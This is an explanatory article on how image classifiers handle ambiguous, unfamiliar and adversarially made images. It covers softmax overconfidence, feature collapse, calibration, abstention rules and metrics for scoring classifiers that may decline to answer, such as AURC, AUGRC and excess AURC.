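# Stress Testing Image Classifiers with Ambiguous, Unfamiliar and Adversarial Images

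## What failing gracefully means and why classifiers do not do it by default

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes set by its developers. Classifiers sort photographs on phones, screen medical scans and pick out pedestrians for driver-assistance systems. Most are neural networks. Developers show the network a large set of labelled images, the training set, and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels. They then usually measure its accuracy on new images from the same source. Almost all of these images show exactly one class from the list, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide to how the network handles a picture that shows two of the classes, or none.

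Stress tests deliberately include images that a classifier cannot classify reliably. A classifier fails gracefully on such an image if it abstains (declines to name a class, usually so that a person or a fallback system decides) or gives probabilities that reflect the doubt, instead of making a confident, arbitrary guess.

### From pixels to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class k is

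pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The network's prediction is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The network learns its weights from a training set, which is a sample from a larger population of images called the training distribution. An image of a kind that is rare or absent in that population is out-of-distribution (OOD), even if it shows one of the network's classes.

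### Four kinds of difficult image

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a deliberately simple task in which a classifier labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. With boat added as a third class, the task can illustrate every kind of image discussed here.

| Kind of image | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: two or more classes are each a reasonable answer | A sparrow perched on the handlebars of a bicycle | Divide the probability between bird and bicycle, or abstain |
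| Out-of-class: no listed class appears | A teapot | Abstain |
| Hard clear: people label it easily, models often get it wrong | A heron seen from behind among reeds | Name "bird"; failing that, abstain |
| Attacker-made: someone built it to cause an error | A plain photograph of a bird, altered until the classifier's answer is "bicycle" | Name "bird"; failing that, abstain |

These kinds overlap a little. "Attacker-made" describes where an image comes from, while the other labels describe what it shows. Besides making invisible changes to pixels, attackers can succeed by rotating or shifting an image, or by trial and error with unaltered photographs, according to Brown and colleagues. The heron may be out-of-distribution if the training set holds few birds seen from behind, but unlike the teapot, it has a correct answer.

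Abstaining appears in every row, but how good a response it is depends on the image. It is the right answer for the teapot. Abstaining on the heron wastes a person's time, though it is far better than a "confident mistake", which Brown and colleagues define as giving one class label when a unanimous panel of people gives the other. They excluded ambiguous pictures from their dataset because no panel could settle whether an answer to one was an error.

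The appropriate responses differ more in a medical setting. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that looks for a cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan shows an implant, which the training set hardly covers, the system should pass the scan to a human expert, who is not confused by implants and whose label can be used in later training. If the scan is of a familiar kind but does not contain enough information to decide, the system should give a probability, which the patient can weigh when choosing further tests. If the picture is not an ultrasound image at all, the system should give no probability and raise an alert. A single "low confidence" flag would not distinguish these three cases, even though each needs a different response.

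### True ambiguity and the decision boundary

Weiss and colleagues formally define an ambiguous image. Let P(c | x) be the probability that image x belongs to class c in the underlying ground truth. The image is truly ambiguous if and only if P(c | x) is greater than zero for more than one class. P is a property of the problem, not the output of a network. Softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so if P were a network's softmax output, every image would count as ambiguous.

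Nobody observes P directly. In simple domains, where people know the subject perfectly, Weiss and colleagues equate true ambiguity with what people find ambiguous. The definition sets no minimum probability for the second class, so an image with a one-in-a-thousand chance of belonging to it counts as ambiguous. Anyone who builds a test set has to choose a more practical threshold.

A trained network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Images on the boundary may be ambiguous, but they may also be clear pictures of a bird that this network handles badly, or pictures of a teapot, which belongs to neither class. Retraining the network moves the boundary, but the sparrow on the handlebars stays as ambiguous as before. A well-trained classifier's boundary should run through the region of ambiguous images. Where it runs outside that region, the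 network misclassifies the clear images between the region and the boundary.

Weiss and colleagues show that a classifier can be uncertain about many images that are not ambiguous. They ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, and took the 300 whose output probabilities were most evenly spread. By their own reading, only 18 of the 300 were plausibly ambiguous. The other 282 included images that showed no valid digit and legible digits that the classifier could not classify with confidence. Their judgment was subjective and covered one classifier on one easy dataset, but even if other readers judged several times as many images to be ambiguous, those images would still be a minority of the 300.

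### Two sources of doubt

Researchers call doubt like that in the sparrow example aleatoric uncertainty, and doubt that comes from ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be evenly split on both questions, but can look up the word and has no way to find out the result of the toss in advance. They note that the source of a system's doubt may not matter if the system has to answer regardless. It matters once the system can refuse, delay or ask for more data.

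*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists camera noise and disagreement among human labellers as sources of aleatoric uncertainty for image classifiers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from small training sets, classes with few examples, gaps in what the training images cover and a model of the wrong form. More training images reduce epistemic uncertainty but do not make the sparrow on the handlebars any less ambiguous.

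Irreducible uncertainty is irreducible only for a given input, though. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when one feature is measured but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a blurred silhouette in a single photograph could be a bird or a distant boat, and a second photograph taken from nearby would resolve the ambiguity.

There is a common way to put numbers on the split. It uses entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probabilities even out. Suppose a developer trains two networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their outputs. On the sparrow, both networks give one half to bird and one half to bicycle. On the teapot, one network gives everything to bird and the other gives everything to bicycle. The averages are identical, one half each, with an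 entropy of one bit. The decomposition that Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, set out is

entropy of the average = disagreement between networks (epistemic) + average entropy of the single networks (aleatoric).

The individual networks' predictions have an average entropy of one bit for the sparrow, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Their average entropy is zero for the teapot, so all of the uncertainty about that image counts as epistemic.

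A single network's softmax output cannot reliably distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and deliberately ambiguous digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing as well. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones well. On the clothing it took arbitrary values, and networks trained on the same data could give the same out-of-distribution image low, high or intermediate entropy. A network still outputs class probabilities for an image that could never occur in the training distribution, but Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for such an image, because the denominator of P(c | x) is the probability of x, which is zero.

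The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are less settled than textbooks suggest. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner left with two opposed hypotheses, much like the two networks given the teapot image. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between hypotheses, but close to zero if it depends on how many hypotheses remain plausible, since only two are left. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two words are used for more than two quantities. They also argue that with finite data, the terms in the decomposition above only estimate how much doubt further data would remove, sometimes very poorly. The distinction is still a good way to describe why an image is difficult, but it is a weaker basis for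 trusting any single number labelled aleatoric or epistemic.

### Confident nonsense from the softmax

The softmax formula has no term for "none of these". Its outputs sum to one over the listed classes, so the probability for the teapot image must be split among bird, bicycle and boat. The least misleading output would be one third for each, but ordinary training doesn't reward that output for teapots because the training set contains none.

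Suppose the network gives the teapot logits of 4 for bird, 1 for bicycle and 0 for boat. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "bird" is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.936. Subtracting 10 from every logit makes all three strongly negative but leaves the confidence at 0.936, because it depends only on the differences between logits. A picture that matches every class badly, but one slightly less badly than the others, can therefore get the same confidence as an excellent match.

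Confidence depends heavily on the size of the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.997, which cuts the stated chance of error from about one in sixteen to about one in 350. This happens with no new evidence, since the picture and the ranking of the classes are the same. Several things can increase the differences between logits, and all of them raise confidence.

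### Why confidence grows far from the training data

The stretching follows from the mathematics in networks built on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give the argument in four steps in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

1. Once it is fixed which units are passing numbers on and which are outputting zero, the whole network reduces to multiplication by a matrix V plus a constant vector a. There are finitely many such on-off patterns, so the space of inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided, convex regions, each with its own V and a.
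2. Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The input moves outward along a straight line. The line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and the regions are finite in number, so beyond some α it stays in a single region for good.
3. In that region the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The constants stay fixed while the gap between the top logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α.
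4. Softmax turns an ever wider gap into a confidence that approaches one.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical in any region, because the scores of two classes with identical rows could stay tied however large the input grew. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every x, and a randomly chosen x has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem also requires that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to valid images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It also does not cover networks built on other activation functions, such as most vision transformers, a newer family of image models.

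Hein and colleagues ran experiments to see what happens inside the valid range. They scaled up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then forced the scaled noise back into the range of valid images, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still got a confidence above 95%. Many valid images therefore have this property, although these ones had to be constructed. On images that had not been optimised, confidence fell only modestly. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 0.949 on its own test set, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise.

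Dividing every logit by a constant does not help in the limit, because a larger scaling factor α cancels the division. Abstaining when confidence is low also fails, because confidence on these inputs is high. Some classifiers do avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centred on the training images, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes once the input is far from every bump. For ReLU networks, special training can raise the α needed for high confidence, but that α remains finite.

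### Feature collapse

An input can cause trouble even if it isn't far away in pixel space. The layers before the last one turn the picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer computes the logits from those features alone. If the teapot's features are the same as a typical bird's, which is called feature collapse, its logits are the same too, and no method that uses only the output can tell the two apart.

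van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it in two dimensions. Their training data are two round clouds of points, one per class, and they follow a grid of unrelated points through the trained network, one of them marked with a star. The network squeezes the plane into what is nearly a single line, and the star, which began well away from both clouds, ends up on top of class data. For the task of separating the clouds this is harmless, since position along the line is all that the task requires. It also discards the information that would have marked the star as unfamiliar.

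The models they studied use deep kernel learning, in which the features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. They prove that the training objective favours collapse in this setting because it includes a penalty that shrinks as the features line up. The proof does not automatically apply to an ordinary softmax classifier. The nearest equivalent there is neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class converge on one point. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the two directly.

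One remedy constrains the features so that distances survive the passage through the network:

K₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K₂ · d(x, x′),

where f gives the features and d measures distance. The lower bound prevents distinct inputs from merging, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes from causing jumps. In one model that van Amersfoort and colleagues tested, the constraint raised the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers from 0.498 to 0.959. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, so 0.498 amounts to guessing. That model still had 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary accuracy test would have given no hint of the fault. The comparison is not a clean one, because the unconstrained model also used a different and older architecture. A second model went from 0.876 to 0.958 under the same change, so the severity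 of the collapse varies a good deal.

### Miscalibration

The stated probabilities may be wrong even on familiar images. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network, a design from the 1990s, with a much more accurate 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the 110-layer network's confidence was well above its accuracy.

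Their explanation builds on the doubled logits. Training minimises a loss equal to −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. For a bird with logits (4, 1, 0) the loss is 0.066, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.003. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by scaling up the logits, and a network with more capacity can do this further. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose because the probabilities got worse.

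The standard account of networks as overconfident needs correcting for recent models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models of the time, particularly those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that later models are underconfident. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the convolutional model ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate vision transformer.

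Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out images, cut ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016. But the constant fits only the kind of image used to choose it. In all the models that Hekler and colleagues tested, confidence rose relative to accuracy on corrupted and unusual photographs. At the two most severe levels of corruption, EVA, another recent model, was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than without it.

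Calibration is also an average over a chosen set of images. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on photographs of birds, bicycles and boats and still assign "bird" a probability of 0.99 for every teapot, because the average includes no teapots. When an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, every answer it can give is wrong, so any confidence is too high.

### The fooling images of 2014

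In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave the best-known early demonstration that classifiers can confidently label meaningless images. They evolved the images with a program that kept the highest-scoring one found so far for each class. At every step, the program picked one of these at random, altered it slightly, ran the result through the classifier and saved it for any class in which it beat the current record. In one version, each pixel mutated independently, which produced images resembling television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular, often repetitive designs.

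Within 200 generations, both versions produced images for every digit that a classifier trained on MNIST labelled with 99.99% confidence. No person would read these images as digits. AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the static images had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. The regular designs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many contained a feature of their target class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Removing some of the repeated features often lowered the confidence slightly, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign that the network responded more to local details than to an object's overall shape.

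Some of the images also fooled a network of a different design. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet the same label that GoogLeNet had. Retraining with the fooling images as a separate class had mixed results. For MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining gave no protection, and evolution still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after every round. For ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network seems to have learned to recognise the output of the pattern generator, because it also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator to the new class.

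Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the cause was how a classifier learns to divide the space of possible images among its classes. The region assigned to "bird" may be far larger than the part that images of real birds occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence however little it resembles a bird. They suggested that a model that also estimated how probable the image itself was could discount such answers, but no model at the time could do this at the scale of ImageNet. Hein and colleagues note that when such models were developed, they too could assign high probability to images unlike anything in their training data.

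## How to score a classifier that may decline to answer

Plain accuracy doesn't specify how to count an abstention. If a tester counts abstentions as errors, the classifier loses nothing by guessing. If the tester ignores them, the classifier can score 100% by answering one easy image and declining the rest. The tester therefore has to decide what an abstention is worth relative to a right answer and a wrong one.

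### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p > c / (1 + c). The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.9 for c = 9 and 0.99 for c = 99. With three classes, the largest probability is always at least one third, so a classifier should never abstain if c is below 0.5.

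This is Chow's rule in different units. *ECUASₙ* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) traces the cost-based approach to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then described an optimal rejection rule and the relation between errors and rejections under it. In the usual version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and γ for an abstention. With several classes, the classifier abstains when its top probability is at most 1 − γ (*Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, 2023). Setting γ = 1/(1 + c) gives the threshold above, so c = 9 corresponds to γ = 0.1. If some mistakes are worse than others, the classifier should pick the class with the lowest expected penalty and abstain if that penalty exceeds γ.

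Chow's rule assumes that the classifier's scores are the true probabilities, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 0.92 are right only 80% of the time. Their confidence exceeds the threshold for c = 9, but each answer loses a point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1), so the classifier would do better to abstain. The confidence of 0.936 that the teapot was a bird also exceeds the threshold, although the true probability is zero.

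The rule does not need fully calibrated probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies, so mistaking 0.93 for 0.97 does no harm when the threshold is 0.9. Errors that put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold do matter, and they may differ between classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, a network that is overconfident about birds but not about boats could be given a higher threshold for "bird".

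### Two classifiers and ten images

Coverage is the share of images that a classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering adds images one at a time, starting with the most confident answer. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls.

Two classifiers each answer the same ten images and get two wrong. When each classifier's answers are ranked by confidence, classifier A's errors are at ranks 3 and 8, and classifier B's are at ranks 6 and 10. The table also gives the points each would earn with c = 9.

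| Coverage | A: selective risk | A: points | B: selective risk | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/5 = 20% | −5 | 0/5 = 0% | +5 |
| 80% | 2/8 = 25% | −12 | 1/8 = 12.5% | −2 |
| 100% | 2/10 = 20% | −10 | 2/10 = 20% | −10 |

Both classifiers have 80% accuracy. But B makes no mistakes when it answers only half the images, while A has a higher error rate at 80% coverage than at full coverage because the two answers it withholds are both right. A classifier that declined all ten images would score 0 points, which is higher than every entry in the table except one.

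Some users cannot assign a loss to an abstention, particularly when errors and referrals are measured in different units, such as missed tumours and hours of a radiologist's time. They may prefer to set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as the one with a fixed loss for abstaining. In all three, the classifier orders images by the expected loss of answering, answers those below a cutoff, and chooses at random whether to answer those at the cutoff. Only the cutoff differs, so one good ordering works for all three goals.

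### Turning the curve into one number

Researchers who compare many methods usually want a single number for the whole ordering. The simplest is AUROC, the fraction of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 such pairs. A gives the right answer the higher confidence in 8 of them and B in 13, so their AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.81.

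AUROC does not depend on the threshold. B loses 2 points at 80% coverage despite its AUROC of 0.81, while A, whose ordering is no better than chance, would gain 2 points by answering only its first two images. AUROC also does not measure how many errors a classifier makes. A classifier C that got half the images wrong, all at ranks 6 to 10, would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) does depend on the number of errors. If Rₖ is the error rate on the k most confident answers out of N, then

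AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

and lower is better. It is the selective risk to expect if someone picks the coverage at random. A scores 0.177 and B scores 0.075. C also scores 0.177, the same as A, because its perfect ordering makes up for its extra errors. A reader who sees only the AURC therefore can't tell a good classifier with a useless rejection score from a poor classifier with an excellent one.

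Excess AURC subtracts the lowest AURC that any ordering could achieve with the same number of errors. For two errors in ten that minimum is 0.031, which leaves 0.145 for A and 0.043 for B, while C gets zero. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses excess AURC as its main measure for comparing networks of different accuracy. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that it leaves out any harm that a rejection method does to the classifier itself. C, for example, gets the best possible score even though it is wrong half the time and few users would want it.

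Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different repair. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, including the declined ones, and call the result generalised risk. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors over all coverage levels, and they derive a formula for it:

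AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy. Better accuracy always lowers it, and so does a better ordering.

They object that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. In the ten-image example, moving an error from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the AURC by 0.100, while moving one from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers it by 0.011. Either move lowers the AUGRC by 0.010. A classifier D with errors at ranks 1 and 10 illustrates this, since it has the same accuracy and AUROC as A.

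| Classifier | Ranks of errors | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 8 | 0.50 | 0.177 | 0.145 | 0.100 |
| B | 6, 10 | 0.81 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| C | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1.00 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.125 |
| D | 1, 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.100 |

Traub and colleagues found the same effect in real results. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a better ordering than another but a worse AURC. A few of its 446 errors, all at very high confidence, caused most of the difference. The images in the two methods' most confident errors were often ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure faults in the test set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC also changed the top three of 13 rejection scores on five of six datasets.

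Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on how the classifier will be used. A team that will act only on the most confident few per cent of answers has good reason to care about errors there. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant part of the curve. Some recent medical papers, such as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), report both areas instead of choosing one.

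### Setting the threshold from labelled images

None of these areas gives a threshold. Developers who do not trust the stated probabilities can choose one by counting errors on labelled images kept out of training. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a CIFAR-10 network with 92.92% accuracy and a target error rate of 5%. Gogulapati fixed up to 21 candidate thresholds for each of five rejection scores in advance, then counted the accepted images and the errors among them at each threshold. A binomial confidence bound turned each pair of counts into an upper limit on the true error rate. With 95% confidence, these limits held simultaneously for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labelled images. Among the thresholds with an upper limit below 5%, Gogulapati chose the one that accepted the most images.

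With 1,000 labelled images and entropy as the rejection score, the network answered 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The error rate was below the 5% target because guaranteeing the target requires a cautious threshold. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores had no threshold that met the target. The target is hard to meet with so few images because, under these bounds, even a threshold with no errors needs 171 accepted images before its upper limit falls below 5%. The study covers one network and one training run, so the exact coverage figures may not carry over to others.

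The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the labelled ones, and stress tests are designed to violate this assumption. Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds for a target error rate of 15% on CIFAR-100. The error rate stayed close to the target on ordinary test images, but the guarantee began to fail when they corrupted the images.

### Scoring the probabilities

When a tester sets the threshold for declining by counting errors, the confidence scores only have to rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct. If a person will read "80% bird" and decide what to do next, about 80% of the answers given with that confidence should also be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To compute it, a tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each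 bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images.

A classifier's confidences can be well calibrated but poorly ordered, or the reverse, as Jaeger and colleagues stress. If classifier A gave all ten of its answers a confidence of 0.8, its ECE would be zero because eight of them are right, but no threshold could separate the errors from the correct answers. B's AUROC, AURC and AUGRC would be the same whether its confidences ran from 0.99 down to 0.90 or, in the same order, from 0.60 down to 0.51.

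Ordinary AURC cannot detect a change in the probabilities that leaves their order intact. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tests how well models mark shadows in overhead images of unfamiliar places. On shadow pixels, ordinary AURC worsened by 0.136, while a version that uses logarithmic loss instead of right-or-wrong scoring worsened by 0.315. The two versions use different scales, so the ratio of 2.3 between them does not cleanly measure the damage that ordinary AURC misses. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), calibration studies tend to report ECE without a risk-coverage analysis, and selective-prediction studies tend to report AURC without checking the probabilities.

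Proper scores penalise both kinds of fault. A score is proper if a classifier can't lower its expected penalty by giving anything other than the true distribution. The logarithmic loss from training is one example, and the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the label, is another. Both extend naturally to soft labels, which are probability distributions over classes, often the shares of people who chose each. For a soft label q and a prediction p, they are

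log loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ and Brier score = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

If half the viewers of the sparrow on the handlebars say "bird" and half say "bicycle", a prediction of one half for each has a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0. The 0.69 is the entropy of the soft label, measured with natural logs, and no prediction can have a lower log loss. A prediction of 0.98 for bird and 0.01 for each of the other two classes has a log loss of 2.31 and a Brier score of 0.47. But if the test set has only the single label "bird", the overconfident prediction scores better, with a log loss of 0.02 against 0.69. The half-and-half prediction would score better over many such images with labels from different people, but a test set with a few ambiguous images and one label each can easily favor the overconfident classifier. The VisAlign photograph dataset has its own distance for comparing predictions with people's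 labels, and its own reliability score. Soft labels over bird, bicycle and boat don't help with the teapot, because it belongs to none of those classes.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration belongs in the main score at all. Traub and colleagues, like Jaeger and colleagues, keep it separate. They argue that a proper score mixes calibration with ordering when a rejection threshold needs only the ordering, and that it excludes any rejection score that is not a set of class probabilities, such as a distance in feature space. Estienne and colleagues call AURC's indifference to calibration "a major flaw". Their alternative starts from the average cost at a given rejection cost γ,

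selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage),

and has the system accept an answer whenever its stated chance of error is at most γ. They then average the result over all values of γ, with a parameter n that sets how much weight each value gets. Inflated confidence now costs points, because it makes the system accept answers that it should have declined. They recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, since the penalty for an error then grows without limit as confidence approaches one.

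Each position suits a different kind of user. A hospital with labelled scans from its own machines can set a threshold by counting errors, so it only needs the classifier to rank images well by how likely it is to be right. A developer who ships one classifier to many customers can't set a single threshold for all of them, because they weigh errors differently. Those customers can apply Chow's rule only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

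### One protocol for every kind of failure

In 2022, four research communities were using separate tests for closely related problems: detecting misclassified images, detecting OOD images, selective classification and uncertainty estimation. Jaeger and colleagues pointed out that all four said their purpose was to prevent a classifier's silent errors, and argued that they should therefore test their methods under one protocol.

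Jaeger and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at the usual test of OOD detection, which mixes familiar images with images from another dataset and measures the AUROC for telling the two groups apart, whether or not the classifier gets each image right. Suppose a classifier correctly names the heron among the reeds and mistakes an ordinary photograph of a bicycle for a boat. If the tester has labeled the heron OOD, a rejection score earns a higher AUROC by rejecting the right answer and accepting the wrong one. People can also disagree about whether an unusual image of a known class counts as familiar. Jaeger and colleagues would replace the OOD label with one that records whether the classifier was wrong.

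They found a different problem in tests of how well methods detect misclassified images. Many methods change how the network trains, and so change which errors it makes. A method that lowers accuracy may get a higher AUROC because the errors it adds are easy to detect. They therefore recommended AURC as the main measure, because it reflects both the number of errors and how they are ranked. They also asked for tests on a wide range of realistic changes to the images, since most earlier work had used either ordinary test images or entirely new classes.

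Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, used six datasets, including wildlife photographs from camera traps and microscope images of tissue. The changes included 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. When a test contained new classes, they counted every image of a new class as an error and removed the misclassified images of known classes, so the result reflected how well a method handled the new classes.

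No published method beat plain softmax confidence across this range. Either plain confidence or confidence averaged over 50 runs with randomly disabled units was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every change except new classes. Methods from OOD detection did best mainly on images far from the training data. For a vision transformer trained on house numbers and shown CIFAR-10 photographs, a feature-distance method beat plain confidence, with an AURC of 0.049 against 0.053. On unfamiliar varieties of CIFAR-100 classes, the same method did worse than plain confidence, with 0.158 against 0.070.

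Switching from AUROC to AURC can change which method scores better. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right. Its developers reported a better AUROC than averaged confidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But the random disabling and averaging used for averaged confidence also made the classifier more accurate, 75.5% against 73.3% on CIFAR-100. Averaged confidence also had the lower average risk there, with an AURC of 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet.

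They also found that many earlier comparisons had underrated the baseline because of rounding. When one logit is far above the rest, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so answers that should rank differently are tied. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers cut the AUROC of plain confidence from 0.9490 to 0.8585 without changing any prediction. Testers can avoid this by using 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling.

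The case for a shared protocol has held up better than the choice of AURC as its main measure. Jaeger also helped develop AUGRC, and Traub and colleagues found the ranking changes on the same benchmark. The softmax result applies to the methods available in 2022, most of which had been tuned for narrower tests.

### Assessing misclassified and unfamiliar images together

Jaeger and colleagues still gave each system one rejection score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (March 2026) argue that one score is not enough to detect both unfamiliar images and unreliable answers. They propose that a system answer only if the image passes two checks: first, that an OOD score is high enough to treat the image as familiar, and then that a confidence score is high enough to trust the answer. The test set mixes familiar and OOD images, and every accepted OOD image counts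 as an error.

Li and colleagues measure the result in two ways. DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and gets right. DS-AURC extends the risk-coverage curve to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs give the same coverage of familiar images, so they take the pair with the lowest risk at each level of coverage and compute the area under the resulting curve.

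A comparison of two CIFAR-100 networks, one trained ordinarily and the other with CutMix, which pastes patches of one picture into another, shows why a joint measure is useful. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate, 77.8% against 77.3%, and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but it had a worse AURC on familiar images. Ordinary training did better on both joint measures, but this result depends on the choice of OOD score. On the benchmark's full collection of far OOD images, which are very different from the training data, ordinary training had the better (lower) DS-AURC with the score used in the example, 0.351 against 0.391. CutMix did better with a score based on nearest neighbours in feature space, 0.312 against 0.335.

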